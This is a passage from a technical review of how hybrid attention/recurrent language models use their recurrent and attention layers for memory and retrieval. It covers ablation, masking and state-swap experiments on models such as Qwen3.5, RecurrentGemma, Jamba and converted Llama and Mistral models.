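| Linear attention only | 34.8 | 33.5 | 34.0 |
| Neither | 34.4 | 34.2 | 33.9 |

All six benchmarks are multiple choice, and guessing would average about 33. So the linear part on its own does no better than no attention at all, and Mistral and the published model do slightly better without it.

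The window-only row is the better evidence, because the linear part had learned to handle only tokens older than the window, and a model running on it alone might fail just because the situation is unfamiliar. The averages also hide some contributions from linear attention. Without it, the published model's MMLU score fell from 58.9 to 55.6, and Llama 3 8B dropped from 71.6 to 65.1 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

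In *Liger*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2025) report a case similar to LoLCATs. They converted Llama 3 8B to use a gated form of linear attention, which is the recurrent part, and a 64-token attention window. The converted model's average score was 67.6 with both parts, 66.2 without the linear attention and 54.2 without the window.

These benchmarks barely test long-range memory. The original Mistral scored 69.93 on WinoGrande, a set of one- or two-sentence puzzles, and scored the same when its attention was cut to a 64-token window with its weights unchanged, presumably because every question fits inside the window. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues limited the attention of a range of unconverted transformers to 64 tokens (the first four and the latest 60) and found that they kept 99% of their average score on the same six benchmarks. A converted model can therefore recover nearly all of the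 original's performance on these benchmarks without remembering anything from beyond its window.

Needle tests do require such memory, and the linear part seems to have worsened performance on them. In one version of the test, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues compared a LoLCATs conversion of Llama 3.1 8B with the unconverted model, both with 128-token windows. In prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the unconverted model found the needle 56.2% of the time and the converted one 14.6%. At 4,000 tokens, the figures were 17.2% and 1.6%.

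### The training objective behind the bypass

To find the cause, Benfeghoul and colleagues repeated the first step of the conversion with three different objectives, then tested linear attention alone, before any fine-tuning. Mistral averaged 46.9 when linear attention was trained to reproduce the original attention weights, and 47.2 when it was trained to reproduce the original output by itself. With LoLCATs' objective, which requires the combined output of the window and linear attention to match the original, the average was 35.4, barely above the 34.4 for no attention.

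A little algebra shows how the combined objective can neglect the linear part. Suppose an original head gives a share $m$ of its attention to tokens outside the window. Its output is

$$y = (1-m)\,y_{\text{near}} + m\,y_{\text{far}},$$

where $y_{\text{near}}$ and $y_{\text{far}}$ are its weighted averages over the two groups of tokens. A converted head that ignores everything outside the window outputs $y_{\text{near}}$, and its squared error is

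$$\lVert y-y_{\text{near}}\rVert^2 = m^2\,\lVert y_{\text{far}}-y_{\text{near}}\rVert^2 .$$

With $m = 0.1$, that is only 1% of the squared distance between the two averages. The combined objective therefore trains the linear part only weakly, except in heads that attend mostly to distant tokens. If linear attention has to match $y$ on its own, it must also account for the nearby tokens that softmax would otherwise handle.

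The training objective is probably not the whole explanation. Liger trains only on next-token prediction, with no output-matching step, yet its recurrent part also adds little. The better objectives clearly helped only Mistral. Llama 3.1 8B, using linear attention alone, scored between 33.9 and 35.5 under all three objectives.

The architecture can carry distant information. Zhang and colleagues converted Llama 3 8B using instruction-following examples packed into sequences of 8,192 tokens, and the converted model failed to retrieve a single passkey from prompts of that length. When they used 10,000 passkey examples for the conversion instead, it retrieved all of them. Windows of 64 tokens stacked across 32 layers nominally reach only about 2,000 tokens, so the linear state must have carried passkeys from the early parts of the prompt at least part of the way. As with Samba, the same architecture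 retrieved distant information once it was trained on a task that required it.

The converted model had that ability only at familiar lengths and failed at 10,240 tokens. *Lizard* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original position codes with learned gates that control how the linear state fades, and its converted models could retrieve from texts of up to 64,000 tokens.

### Three remedies

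Benfeghoul and colleagues proposed three ways to make a converted model use its linear attention. The simplest trains linear attention alone to imitate the original attention weights and adds the window only at test time. The model never trains with both, so it cannot learn to rely on the window instead.

HedgeCATs starts the same way but then briefly fine-tunes the model with both parts active. The third method, scheduled sliding-window dropout, switches off the window at random during fine-tuning, 90% of the time in the first epoch, 75% in the second and 50% after that. It follows the same principle as SWAX's random-window training, except that it sometimes removes the short-range route completely.

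| Method | Mistral, both parts | Mistral, window only | Llama 3, both parts | Llama 3, window only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoLCATs | 65.5 | 65.6 | 67.6 | 66.1 |
| Window added at test time | 66.0 | 61.7 | 67.9 | 61.8 |
| HedgeCATs, one epoch | 65.8 | 65.1 | 69.0 | 66.0 |
| Window dropout, five epochs | 66.3 | 64.0 | 68.6 | 64.7 |

All three remedies beat LoLCATs with both parts active, and all three models lose accuracy when the linear part is off. But with HedgeCATs, Mistral's accuracy drops by less than a point, and longer fine-tuning reduces the drop further. Even with window dropout, the drop shrank between the first and fifth epochs, from 3.8 to 2.3 points for Mistral and from 5.5 to 3.9 for Llama 3, mostly because the window alone became more accurate.

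The table also shows that a component that performs poorly by itself can still improve results when combined with another. After the first step of the simplest remedy, Llama 3's linear attention alone averaged 34.6, about the same as guessing, but adding it to sliding-window attention raised the average from 61.8 to 67.9.

Linear attention may help mainly by giving attention heads somewhere to put spare weight, rather than by adding memory of the text. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful. Trained transformers tend to put it on the first few tokens, called attention sinks, and performance can collapse when a sliding window no longer includes them. About three quarters of the benefit of linear attention in the simplest remedy comes from HellaSwag, where Llama 3 scored 44.5 with the window alone and 71.7 with the window and linear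 attention together. But in tests by Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues, an unconverted Llama 3 8B with a 64-token window that included the first four tokens scored 78.8 on HellaSwag, almost the same as its 79.1 with full attention, even though those four tokens contain very little of the passage.

This would also explain the effect of LoLCATs' fine-tuning. With a plain 64-token window, the original Mistral scored 51.2 on HellaSwag. After fine-tuning with both the window and linear attention active, the window alone scored 70.6. The model had apparently learned to work without its attention sinks, so linear attention had little to add. A window-only test that keeps the first four tokens would distinguish the two explanations, because any remaining benefit of linear attention would be more likely to come from the text it stores.

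### Two masks for Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H

A converted model has only a few tens of millions of tokens to learn to use its new layers. But Qwen3.5-4B (24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 full-attention layers) and Nemotron-H-4B (24 Mamba-2 layers and 4 full-attention layers) had recurrent layers throughout pretraining. Lee, Singh and colleagues measured how much of a document's content reaches a question through each kind of layer in *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026).

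They divided each prompt into two segments, the document and the question. Write $\sigma(t)$ for the segment that contains token $t$. In the recurrence-only condition, they added a mask to the attention score between a query at position $t$ and a key at position $s$:

$$M_{t,s} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le t \text{ and } \sigma(s)=\sigma(t),\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A score of $-\infty$ becomes a weight of zero, so the question's tokens can attend to one another but not to the document. In the attention-only condition, attention works normally, but the recurrent state starts again from zero at the first token of the question:

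$$S_t = \begin{cases} w_t & \text{if } t \text{ is the first token of the question},\\ f_t(S_{t-1}) + w_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $f_t$ stands for whatever the layer does to its old state, such as fading it, and $w_t$ is the new token's contribution.

These are the two interventions from the door-code example, with the cut at the end of the document. As in that example, they show only how information crosses the cut.

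Lee and colleagues used questions from six datasets, with an average context of 84,000 tokens. The table gives Qwen3.5's accuracy before and after three kinds of fine-tuning.

| Qwen3.5-4B | Both routes | Attention only | Recurrence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 30.2% | 20.2% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| With added loss through recurrence | 38.5% | 23.7% | 22.8% |
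| With added loss through attention | 35.6% | 28.0% | 11.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the model keeps two thirds of its accuracy when only attention can reach the document, and a sixth when only the recurrent state can. The state still matters, because the model needed both routes for at least roughly 5% of the questions. Even if the two restricted conditions never succeeded on the same question, their accuracies would add up to only 25.3%.

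Ordinary fine-tuning on question answering widened the imbalance. It improved attention-only accuracy by almost five points but did not change recurrence-only accuracy. On Quest, a text-adventure task, fine-tuning raised the success rate from 27% to 78.5% with both routes, from 6% to 52% with attention only, and from 2.5% to 4% with recurrence only.

The recurrent layers are still in use. Switching them off completely raised Qwen3.5's loss on books by 3.7, while switching off attention raised it by 1.3. On a retrieval task, switching off the recurrent layers raised the loss by 1.5, and switching off attention raised it by 5.3. The recurrent layers evidently help a lot with ordinary prediction, which depends largely on nearby text, but carry few answers from the document to the question.

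### Copied and inferred answers

How much Qwen3.5 depends on attention varies with the question. Lee and colleagues classed a question as verbatim if its answer appeared word for word in the document, and as non-verbatim if the model had to infer it. When only attention could reach the document, Qwen3.5 kept 63% of its normal accuracy on verbatim questions and 46% on non-verbatim ones. The difference was smaller between questions that needed one piece of evidence, where it kept 60%, and those that needed several, where it kept 50%.

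Lee and colleagues conclude that attention is better at recovering exact details, while the recurrent state helps more with combining information. That fits Lindqvist and Orvieto's results on rare words. The comparison is indirect, though. Inferred answers may be easier to disrupt, so resetting the state could hurt them more even if the state carried no particular evidence. Comparing the two kinds of question in the recurrence-only condition would be a better test, but the original model's overall accuracy there is only 5%, which is too low for a useful comparison.

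### A loss that forces the recurrent route

To make the model use its recurrent state, Lee and colleagues processed each training example twice, once normally and once with attention to the document blocked. They trained on the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the same loss in the recurrence-only condition, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. They halved the number of training steps to keep the total computation equal.

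Recurrence-only accuracy rose from 5.0% to 22.8%, while attention-only accuracy fell by little more than a point. With both routes available, Qwen3.5 scored 3.9 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, and Nemotron-H 5.2 points higher. Most of the improvement was on the datasets with longer contexts. On NarrativeQA, which asks about whole books and film scripts, Qwen3.5 rose from 24.4% to 33.7%, but on DROP, which uses short passages, it fell from 48.6% to 46.9%. In one navigation task, its success rate rose from 46% to 73% over 100 games.

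As a control, blocking the recurrent route in the second pass instead improved Qwen3.5's normal accuracy by only one point, so training with a mask doesn't by itself explain the larger gain. But it also raised recurrence-only accuracy to 11.3%, even though the loss from that pass gives the model no practice in carrying the document through its recurrent state. Part of the rise to 22.8% may therefore reflect something more general than better recurrent memory, such as a greater tolerance for missing context.

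Training is probably not the only limit on what the state carries. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that linear layers are good at using knowledge and very short contexts, and that models need attention to recall information from more than a few hundred tokens back. It also warns that simple needle tests can miss this weakness. In its experiments, models with only linear layers scored at least 99.4% on needles at 500 tokens but did worse on a harder recall task at every length. Its account of hybrids is a conjecture that these experiments suggest but don't test. The jump from 5.0% to 22.8% shows that Qwen3.5's state could carry much more than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. It is unknown how much of the remaining gap to 38.5% could be closed by further training.

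### A global hybrid under local conditions

In the recurrence-only condition, Qwen3.5 must rely on its recurrent state for the document, much as Griffin does for text that has left its window. Griffin was trained with that restriction from the start, but Qwen3.5 could always read the document directly, so its training did little to teach it to store answers in its state or retrieve them. Its 5.1% is therefore a poor estimate of what the state carries in a local hybrid.

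The mask also blocks more context than a real window does. In RecurrentGemma, the question tokens can still attend to the last 2,000 or so tokens, which may contain information that stacked windows have relayed from further back. In Qwen3.5, the mask hides even the final sentence of the document from the question. It also hides the first tokens of the prompt, and if the model uses those as attention sinks, some of the fall to 5.1% comes from damage to the attention layers. Placing the answer inside the question segment would reveal such damage.

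The attention-only condition has a similar problem because its empty state is unfamiliar to the model. Other experiments on Qwen3.5 avoid this by swapping in the state from another prompt. Still, the 20.2% accuracy is a lower bound on what attention can carry across the boundary, and it is four times the accuracy of the recurrent route.

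## Switching off attention in RecurrentGemma and Jamba

RecurrentGemma and Jamba fail at needle-in-a-haystack retrieval when researchers switch off all their attention heads. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) conclude that only attention contributes to retrieval in these models. Their experiments show that attention performs a necessary step, but some of the results suggest that the recurrent layers help prepare the lookup. The experiments also reveal very little about distant context.

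### Jamba's four attention layers

AI21 Labs released the first Jamba in March 2024. *Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz et al., 2024) describes a model with four blocks of eight layers, each block with one global attention layer and seven Mamba layers. A feed-forward layer follows each attention or Mamba layer, and every second feed-forward layer is a mixture of experts, a set of 16 alternative networks from which a router picks two for each token. The model has 52 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion per token. Since only four layers need an attention cache, the cache for a text of 256,000 tokens takes up 4 GB, compared with 32 GB for Mixtral, a transformer with a similar number of active parameters.

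Most transformers give their attention layers explicit information about each token's position in the text. Jamba has no such position encoding, and adding a common type made little difference in tests with 1.3-billion-parameter versions. Lieber and colleagues presume that the attention layers get this information from the Mamba layers before them, which are recurrent and process the tokens in order.

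Lieber and colleagues also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with Mamba layers and no attention. It did fairly well on most tasks but scored only 48.8 on IMDB, in which the model labels film reviews as positive or negative. A transformer scored 84.1 and a hybrid 90.9. The prompts contained labelled examples, but the Mamba model often didn't follow their format and gave answers such as "Very Good" or "3/10". Lieber and colleagues suspected that it had trouble forming induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed. In the hybrid, they found 12 heads that attended from the final colon, where the next label was due, to the labels in the examples. All three of the hybrid's attention layers contained such heads.

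Lieber and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. They did not ablate the heads, and the hybrid was a small test model without experts. Some of the heads are in the first attention layer, so no earlier attention head could have copied each token's identity to the next position, as happens in the induction circuit that Elhage and colleagues described. If these heads find the labels because each label follows a colon, the Mamba layers must have passed that information along. The heads might instead just pick out words such as "Positive", which would not require information about the preceding token.

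### Removing heads by entropy

In *Contextual Sparsity as a Tool for Mechanistic Understanding of Retrieval*, Zani, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention in RecurrentGemma-2B and found that the model could no longer retrieve any needles. Keeping two of the ten heads preserved nearly all of its retrieval. Michalak and Abreu then extended the experiment to RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. Jamba-Mini-1.6 belongs to the instruction-tuned line that AI21 introduced in *Jamba-1.5* (2024) and, like the first Jamba, has 32 layers, four of which are attention layers.

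To decide which heads to keep, they computed the entropy of each head's attention weights $a_t$,

$$H = -\sum_t a_t \log_2 a_t .$$

In each attention layer, they kept the $k$ heads with the lowest entropy, whose attention weights are the most concentrated, and set the output of the others to zero. The idea is that a focused head is more likely to be retrieving something. But a head that puts all its weight on an attention sink, such as the first token of the prompt, has an entropy of 0, so this method would keep it.

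The needle was a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. Michalak and Abreu hid it in essays by Paul Graham, using 100 prompts that combined ten depths with ten lengths of up to 4,096 tokens. The needle and the question were the same in every prompt. An answer earned five points for reproducing the sentence exactly, four for reproducing it with corrected grammar, and up to three for containing some of its key phrases. The percentages below are shares of the maximum score, so 50% doesn't mean that the model found half of the needles.

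A model first processes the whole prompt, which also produces the first output token, and then generates the remaining tokens one at a time. Michalak and Abreu ran every test in two versions, one that removed heads only during generation and one that also removed them during prompt processing. The table shows results for the first version. The score fell quickly when fewer heads were kept than the number in the third column.

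| Model | Heads per attention layer | Heads kept at the threshold | Score with no heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecurrentGemma-2B | 10 | 1 | 0% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 16 | 2 | 0% |
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | 32 | 4 | about 3% |

The score of 3% comes from Michalak's bachelor's thesis on the same experiments, *Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers*. The published paper reports it as complete failure, which is reasonable, since a few stray key phrases could produce such a score. Jamba scored perfectly with 27 or more heads per layer, then declined slowly until about six were left. RecurrentGemma-2B improved as it lost heads, until only one remained.

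Michalak and Abreu then tried to restore retrieval without attention by giving the models the context and question twice. On the second pass, a recurrent layer has already processed the question, so it could in principle store only the information needed to answer it. But both RecurrentGemma models still scored 0% and Jamba about 3%.

Removing heads while the model read the prompt dropped RecurrentGemma-2B, the smallest model, below 20% almost immediately but barely changed the results of Jamba, the largest. Michalak and Abreu suggest that larger models tolerate this better. They also note that RecurrentGemma reuses the damaged keys and values in its cache, whereas they ran Jamba without a cache. The lack of a cache alone could explain Jamba's results, because Jamba then has to process the prompt again for every new token. The heads are probably missing from that processing in both versions,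 except when the model produces its first output token.

### Damage beyond retrieval

Switching off attention also affects the layers that remain. RecurrentGemma-2B's first attention layer is the third of 26 layers, so zeroing its output gives the 23 layers above it inputs unlike those they were trained on. In Jamba, the change can also send tokens to different experts. Michalak and Abreu acknowledge that every layer after the first removal works with imperfect inputs. A recurrent layer could therefore have the needle in its state but fail to output it because the signals that normally open its output gate have changed, and giving the prompt twice would not fix this.

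Some of the models' answers suggest damage of this kind. With attention off in both stages, RecurrentGemma-2B answered the question about San Francisco by repeating "I am a programmer." Zani and colleagues found that the quality of the model's text declined only modestly, but they had removed attention just during generation.

Michalak and Abreu also tested Jamba on two general benchmarks, this time removing heads while it read the prompt. On GLUE, a set of short language tasks such as judging sentiment, Jamba lost 9.1 points with five heads left per layer and 6.6 points with none. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, it lost about 6 points with five heads left and about 42 with none, leaving it close to guessing, so removing every head damages more than the ability to find a planted sentence.

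Oddly, Jamba did better on GLUE with no heads than with five, which Michalak and Abreu take as a sign that entropy is a poor way to choose heads. Their abstract says that 15% of the heads, or five out of 32, preserve nearly perfect retrieval and 84% of MMLU performance. According to Michalak, however, Jamba's score fell by 7.4% on MMLU and by 16.4% on the needle test, so the 84% appears to be the share of needle performance that remained, rather than MMLU performance.

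Other hybrids also lose general abilities without attention. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed attention from Falcon-H1-0.5B, which runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side in every layer. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.6 to 17.7, and its score on HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations, fell from 51.2 to 36.9.

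They also compared removing attention with removing randomly chosen layers, a control that Michalak and Abreu did not run. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers, six of which use attention. Removing those six lowered its average score on five benchmarks from 47.6 to 21.0, and removing six random layers lowered it to 20.6. A large drop in benchmark scores after an ablation may therefore reflect how much computation was removed more than which type of layer was removed.

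Perplexity in the same experiment seems to tell a different story, since it rose to 625 without attention and to an average of 41,154 without six random layers. But almost all of that average comes from a single trial that happened to remove the first layer of the model. In the other four trials, perplexity averaged 350, so removing attention did somewhat more damage than removing other layers. (In this model, each removal also took out the feed-forward part of the layer.)

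Michalak and Abreu did not remove recurrent layers and repeat the needle test, which their claim about retrieval needs as a control. Zeng and colleagues found that zeroing the first three recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-9B also eliminated its retrieval. By the reasoning Michalak and Abreu apply to attention, retrieval would depend on those recurrent layers. Both kinds of layer may be necessary, or either ablation may simply break the model.

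### Editing the attention weights

Michalak and Abreu's second set of experiments, on RecurrentGemma-2B alone, changes attention more selectively. All heads stay active, but the researchers edit their weights in one of four ways:

- *Omit* sets the weights on the needle's tokens to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.
- *Only* keeps the weights on the needle's tokens and sets the rest to zero.
- *Binary* does the same as *Only*, then gives every needle token the average of their weights.
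- *Null* sets all weights to zero.

They applied these edits separately during prompt processing and during generation. The table gives the score for each combination. *Omit* and *Binary* in generation share a column because their scores were the same. There is no *Null* column because removing all attention during generation had already reduced retrieval to zero.

| Edit while reading the prompt | No edit in generation | *Only* in generation | *Omit* or *Binary* in generation |
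|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 85.7% | 3.7% |
| *Null* | 68.8% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| *Only* | 70.6% | 18.2% | 0.1% |
| *Omit* | 63.0% | 53.0% | 0.0% |
| *Binary* | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Michalak and Abreu infer from these results that retrieval has two requirements. Attention must be able to read the needle during generation, and the model needs enough of the surrounding context during reading or generation. The *Only* column shows the second requirement. When generation can attend only to the needle, the score is 85.7% after normal reading and 17.0% if attention was also off during reading.

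They also conclude that the exact attention weights matter, because *Binary* causes retrieval to fail. But they noticed that when generation starts, the weights peak at the needle token that the model has to produce next. Retrieval may fail simply because averaging the weights removes that peak, so attention no longer indicates which token comes next.

The model scores 0.0% with *Omit* in both stages, which is the best evidence that the recurrent state can't deliver the needle by itself. The recurrent layers still read the needle, and attention still works on every other token, so the model is less damaged than in a full ablation. This result therefore supports Michalak and Abreu's claim more strongly than the collapse they emphasise, though it concerns one sentence in one small model.

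The *Null* row counts against the broader claim that recurrent layers contribute nothing. In its first column, with attention off for the entire prompt and back on for generation, the model scored 68.8%, well above the unedited model's 50.3%. While the model was reading the prompt, only the recurrent layers and their short convolutions could move information between tokens, so anything the needle's keys and values contained about neighbouring words must have come through them. That information would be useful here, because the question repeats most of the needle's opening words. Once the model has produced "San Francisco is", an induction head can find the same words in the needle and copy what follows, provided that the position after those words contains information about what came before it.

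This result is also hard to explain if damaged keys and values caused RecurrentGemma-2B's early fall in the head-removal test. A cache built without any attention should be at least as damaged, yet retrieval from it worked better than normal.

### Needles outside the window

RecurrentGemma's attention reaches back 2,048 tokens, and half of the ten prompt lengths are longer than that. Based on the lengths and depths tested, about 18 of the 100 needles were more than 2,048 tokens before the end of the prompt. Only the prompts containing those needles could test whether the model retrieves distant information.

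The score of 3.7% with *Omit* in generation alone suggests how well the unedited model retrieves distant needles. Hiding a needle that has already left the window changes nothing, so on these prompts the edited model should behave like the unedited one. Retrieval should fail when the hidden needle is still inside the window. If it did, all 3.7 points came from distant needles.

In their published paper, Michalak and Abreu write that the successes occur only when the needle is inside the window, but Michalak's thesis puts them all outside it. The maps of score by prompt length and needle depth support the thesis. The successes form a triangle that begins at a prompt length of 2,387 tokens, the first length tested above 2,048, and widens as the prompts get longer. Successes outside the window would form this shape, because the part of the prompt that attention can't reach grows with the prompt's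 length. Needles inside the window also occur in all the shorter prompts, so successes there would not begin at 2,387 tokens. The map for the unedited model looks roughly like this triangle combined with the successes inside the window.

So the unedited model finds only a few distant needles. It scores 3.7 points on the 18 prompts with distant needles, about a fifth of the maximum, and 46.6 points on the other 82, where the needle is inside the window, or 57%.

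It is uncertain how the distant needles reached the answer. According to Michalak, the software applied RecurrentGemma's window only during generation, not while the model read the prompt. If so, the question's tokens could attend directly to a needle 4,000 tokens earlier, and the model was not working as a local hybrid at that stage. This would fit the low score, because RecurrentGemma never learned to attend over such distances, and SWAX models also failed when their windows were enlarged after training. If the window did apply to the prompt, stacked windows or the recurrent state could have carried the needle part of the way. In either case, the model had to use attention to read the needle at some point, because it also failed in these cases when the needle was hidden from attention during both prompt reading and generation.

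The thesis suggests that the first output token, which the model computes while reading, might steer the rest of the answer, or that the keys and values of later tokens might contain information about the needle. A third possibility is that attention retrieved the needle during reading and the recurrent state then carried the result into generation. None of the experiments distinguishes between these explanations.

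The ablations therefore can't reveal much about distant context. On needles outside the window, RecurrentGemma-2B scored only a fifth of the maximum with attention on, so switching it off couldn't lower the score much. In Jamba, global attention could reach every needle, so the recurrent state didn't need to carry any of them. Michalak and Abreu also suggest that the recurrent layers of hybrids don't develop the fuzzy memory that researchers see in purely recurrent models. But their scoring only gives credit for phrases from the needle, so it would miss a recurrent state that retained the topic of a distant passage.

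### Gather and aggregate heads

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, divide retrieval into two steps, which makes it easier to attribute to particular layers. Suppose a prompt lists pairs such as "scallops:84", one per line, and then asks for the value of "scallops". First, a gather head collects the contents of each line into the line break that ends it, so that this one position represents the whole pair. In a later layer, an aggregate head attends from the end of the prompt to all the line breaks, gives most weight to the one that matches "scallops", and copies out its value.

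Bick and colleagues isolated these heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, by removing layers from the top one at a time. Scores on knowledge tests declined steadily, while the MMLU score held up until they removed one particular layer, when it dropped sharply. They kept that layer and everything below it, which left a model of about 4 billion parameters. They then removed single layers from this smaller model and found that its top two, layers 16 and 17, were both critical for MMLU.

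They then removed all but one head from each of those two layers. The model still scored 66.3% on MMLU. Without either of the two remaining heads, it scored about 25%, the same as guessing, while its average on the knowledge tests stayed at 39%. To check that the heads worked as described, they restricted the gather head to tokens within one answer option and the aggregate head to the tokens that end each option. MMLU accuracy did not change, so attending to those tokens was enough.

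The full Llama model has other components that can partly replace the gather head or the aggregate head. With 20 pairs in the list, it answered correctly 85.6% of the time, compared with 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head.

MMLU tests knowledge, but the model has to answer with a letter. Once it has chosen an answer, it must look up the letter beside that answer in the prompt. Jamba's loss of 42 points may therefore be partly a failure of retrieval. The damage to Falcon-H1's predictions suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Testing Jamba without attention on questions where it scores the full text of each answer would help separate failed retrieval from other causes.

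Purely recurrent models also learn to gather and aggregate, but their aggregate heads are less precise and spread weight onto neighbouring tokens. Bick and colleagues tested how much this matters in Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model whose layers they had trained separately, each to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama. It scored 33% on MMLU. Replacing one recurrent head in layer 17 with Llama's attention head raised the score to 44%, and replacing a second raised it to 50%. Replacing an entire layer elsewhere usually had little effect or made the model worse.

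In hybrids trained from scratch, attention takes over the aggregate role. Zamba2-7B has one global attention layer for every six Mamba-2 layers. Bick and colleagues selected nine attention heads that mattered for MMLU and blocked them only at the final position, where the model chooses its answer. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%. This changes much less than switching off attention everywhere, because the model processes the rest of the prompt normally. Accuracy on knowledge tests stayed at about 70%, although those tests score several words of each answer and the block affects only the last position.

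Zeng and colleagues applied the same layer-by-layer pruning to Qwen3.5-9B. However many recurrent layers they kept, retrieval stayed at chance until they included layer 19, which uses full attention. Including that layer raised accuracy to 67% of the full model's, after correcting for guessing. With 24 of its 32 layers, the model kept 94% of its performance on retrieval but only 47% on knowledge tests.

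These experiments show where the lookup is completed, but not which layers gather, because Bick and colleagues left Zamba2's gathering intact. Recurrent layers could well do the gathering, since it only requires combining a few neighbouring tokens. When attention was off during reading in RecurrentGemma-2B, only the recurrent layers could have done any gathering, and the model still scored 68.8%. *The Key Handoff* (2026) also finds that recurrent layers supply information that attention needs for the lookup, and that in four of seven hybrids retrieval can continue past the last attention layer.

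In a local hybrid, an aggregate head can only read summaries that are still inside the window. If the line about scallops is 3,000 tokens back, both the line and its line break have left the attention cache. RecurrentGemma's attention could then complete the lookup only if the recurrent state or a chain of windows had carried the pair to a position inside the current window. Removing attention makes the lookup fail in either case, so this kind of experiment can't show which route carried the pair.

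## Swapping recurrent state between prompts in Qwen3.5

Switching attention off shows that a lookup needs attention, but it doesn't show what the recurrent layers contribute. Two groups studied this in autumn 2026 by moving stored values between prompts in Qwen3.5, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can't look up anything in an earlier text when it has only that text's recurrent state. Zeng and colleagues found that the recurrent state determines which item the model looks up.

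Qwen3.5 models repeat three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer. The 4-billion-parameter model has 24 recurrent layers, and *LatentPort* (Villani, 2026) lists each layer's state as 32 matrices of 128 by 128 numbers. The states total 12,582,912 numbers, about 273 times the recurrent state of RecurrentGemma-2B, so if this model forgets a short list, too little space in the state is unlikely to be the reason.

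### Keeping one store and emptying the other

In their first procedure, split-prefill, Afendulev and colleagues divide each prompt into a context and a question. The model processes the context once, and they save the attention cache and the recurrent state, which here includes the last few convolution inputs. The model then processes the question with both stores, only the cache, or only the state. A missing store starts empty. Lee and colleagues did much the same thing with masks, but Afendulev and colleagues used short contexts and tested one ability at a time.

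The procedure is easy to get wrong. Many public implementations of recurrent layers use a restored state only if the next input is a single token. If the software processes the whole question at once, the layers start again from zero without any error message, and the model appears to have lost all the earlier information. Afendulev and colleagues had this problem with one model, where restoring the state changed the output scores by exactly 0. When they fed in the question token by token, the largest change was 12.1. They required this check for every model, which makes it less likely that this error caused their most striking result, a score of zero.

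They used four tasks:

- *Dictionary*: the context has 15 to 30 entries, and the question asks for the value of one key.
- *List*: the context has 4 to 10 words, and the question asks for the word at a certain position.
- *Language*: the context is an instruction to answer only in French, for example, and the question is in English.
- *Persona*: the context describes a character, such as a pirate, and another language model judges whether the answer to a neutral question fits that character.

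The table gives accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B.

| Model and task | Both stores | State only | Cache only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, dictionary | 100% | 0% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, list | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, language | 97% | 70% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, persona | 69% | 49% | 14% |
| Falcon-H1-3B, dictionary | 100% | 0% | 64% |
| Falcon-H1-3B, list | 96% | 0% | 83% |
| Falcon-H1-3B, language | 94% | 79% | 1% |
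| Falcon-H1-3B, persona | 71% | 28% | 6% |

With only the state, both models got all 600 dictionary questions and all 600 list questions wrong. A model that remembered the words in a list but not their order would get 10% to 25% of the list questions right by guessing. Either the state doesn't let the model produce words from the list, or the scoring, which counts only the first word, missed correct answers that weren't in the expected form. Making the model choose among the stored words would be a more sensitive test.

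Afendulev and colleagues tested nine hybrids, and none scored above 2% on either lookup task with the state alone. The language and persona results varied more between models. Falcon-H1-34B scored 41% on language with the state and 25% with the cache, but 18% on persona with the state and 33% with the cache. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 still showed the original pattern, though its cache-only persona score rose to 31%.

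### A cache from one context and a state from another

Some of these failures could occur because the model is not used to an empty store. Afendulev and colleagues avoid this problem in their second procedure, state-swap, which combines the attention cache from one context with the recurrent state from another.

Suppose context A contains the entry "lamp=copper" and an instruction to answer in French, while context B contains "lamp=silver" and an instruction to answer in German. When the model gets the cache from A and the state from B and is then asked about the lamp, it answers in German that the value is copper. Both Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B took the value from the cache and the language from the state in all 600 mixed cases, and Falcon-H1-3B did so in 99%. Larger Falcon models did so less often, in 87% to 89% of cases with 7 billion parameters and about 71% with 34 billion.

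In this example, attention can still read the instruction to answer in French, but the model doesn't follow it. Afendulev and colleagues demonstrated this difference by asking models which language they were supposed to use. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B gave the language's English name (e.g. "French") 90% of the time and its native name (e.g. "Français") 5% of the time. With only the state, it gave the English name 10% of the time and the native name 95% of the time.

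The state does carry one exact fact here, which of 20 languages to use. But the language affects every word of the answer, whereas a dictionary value matters only if the question is about it. The model also doesn't have to select the language from a set of similar entries.

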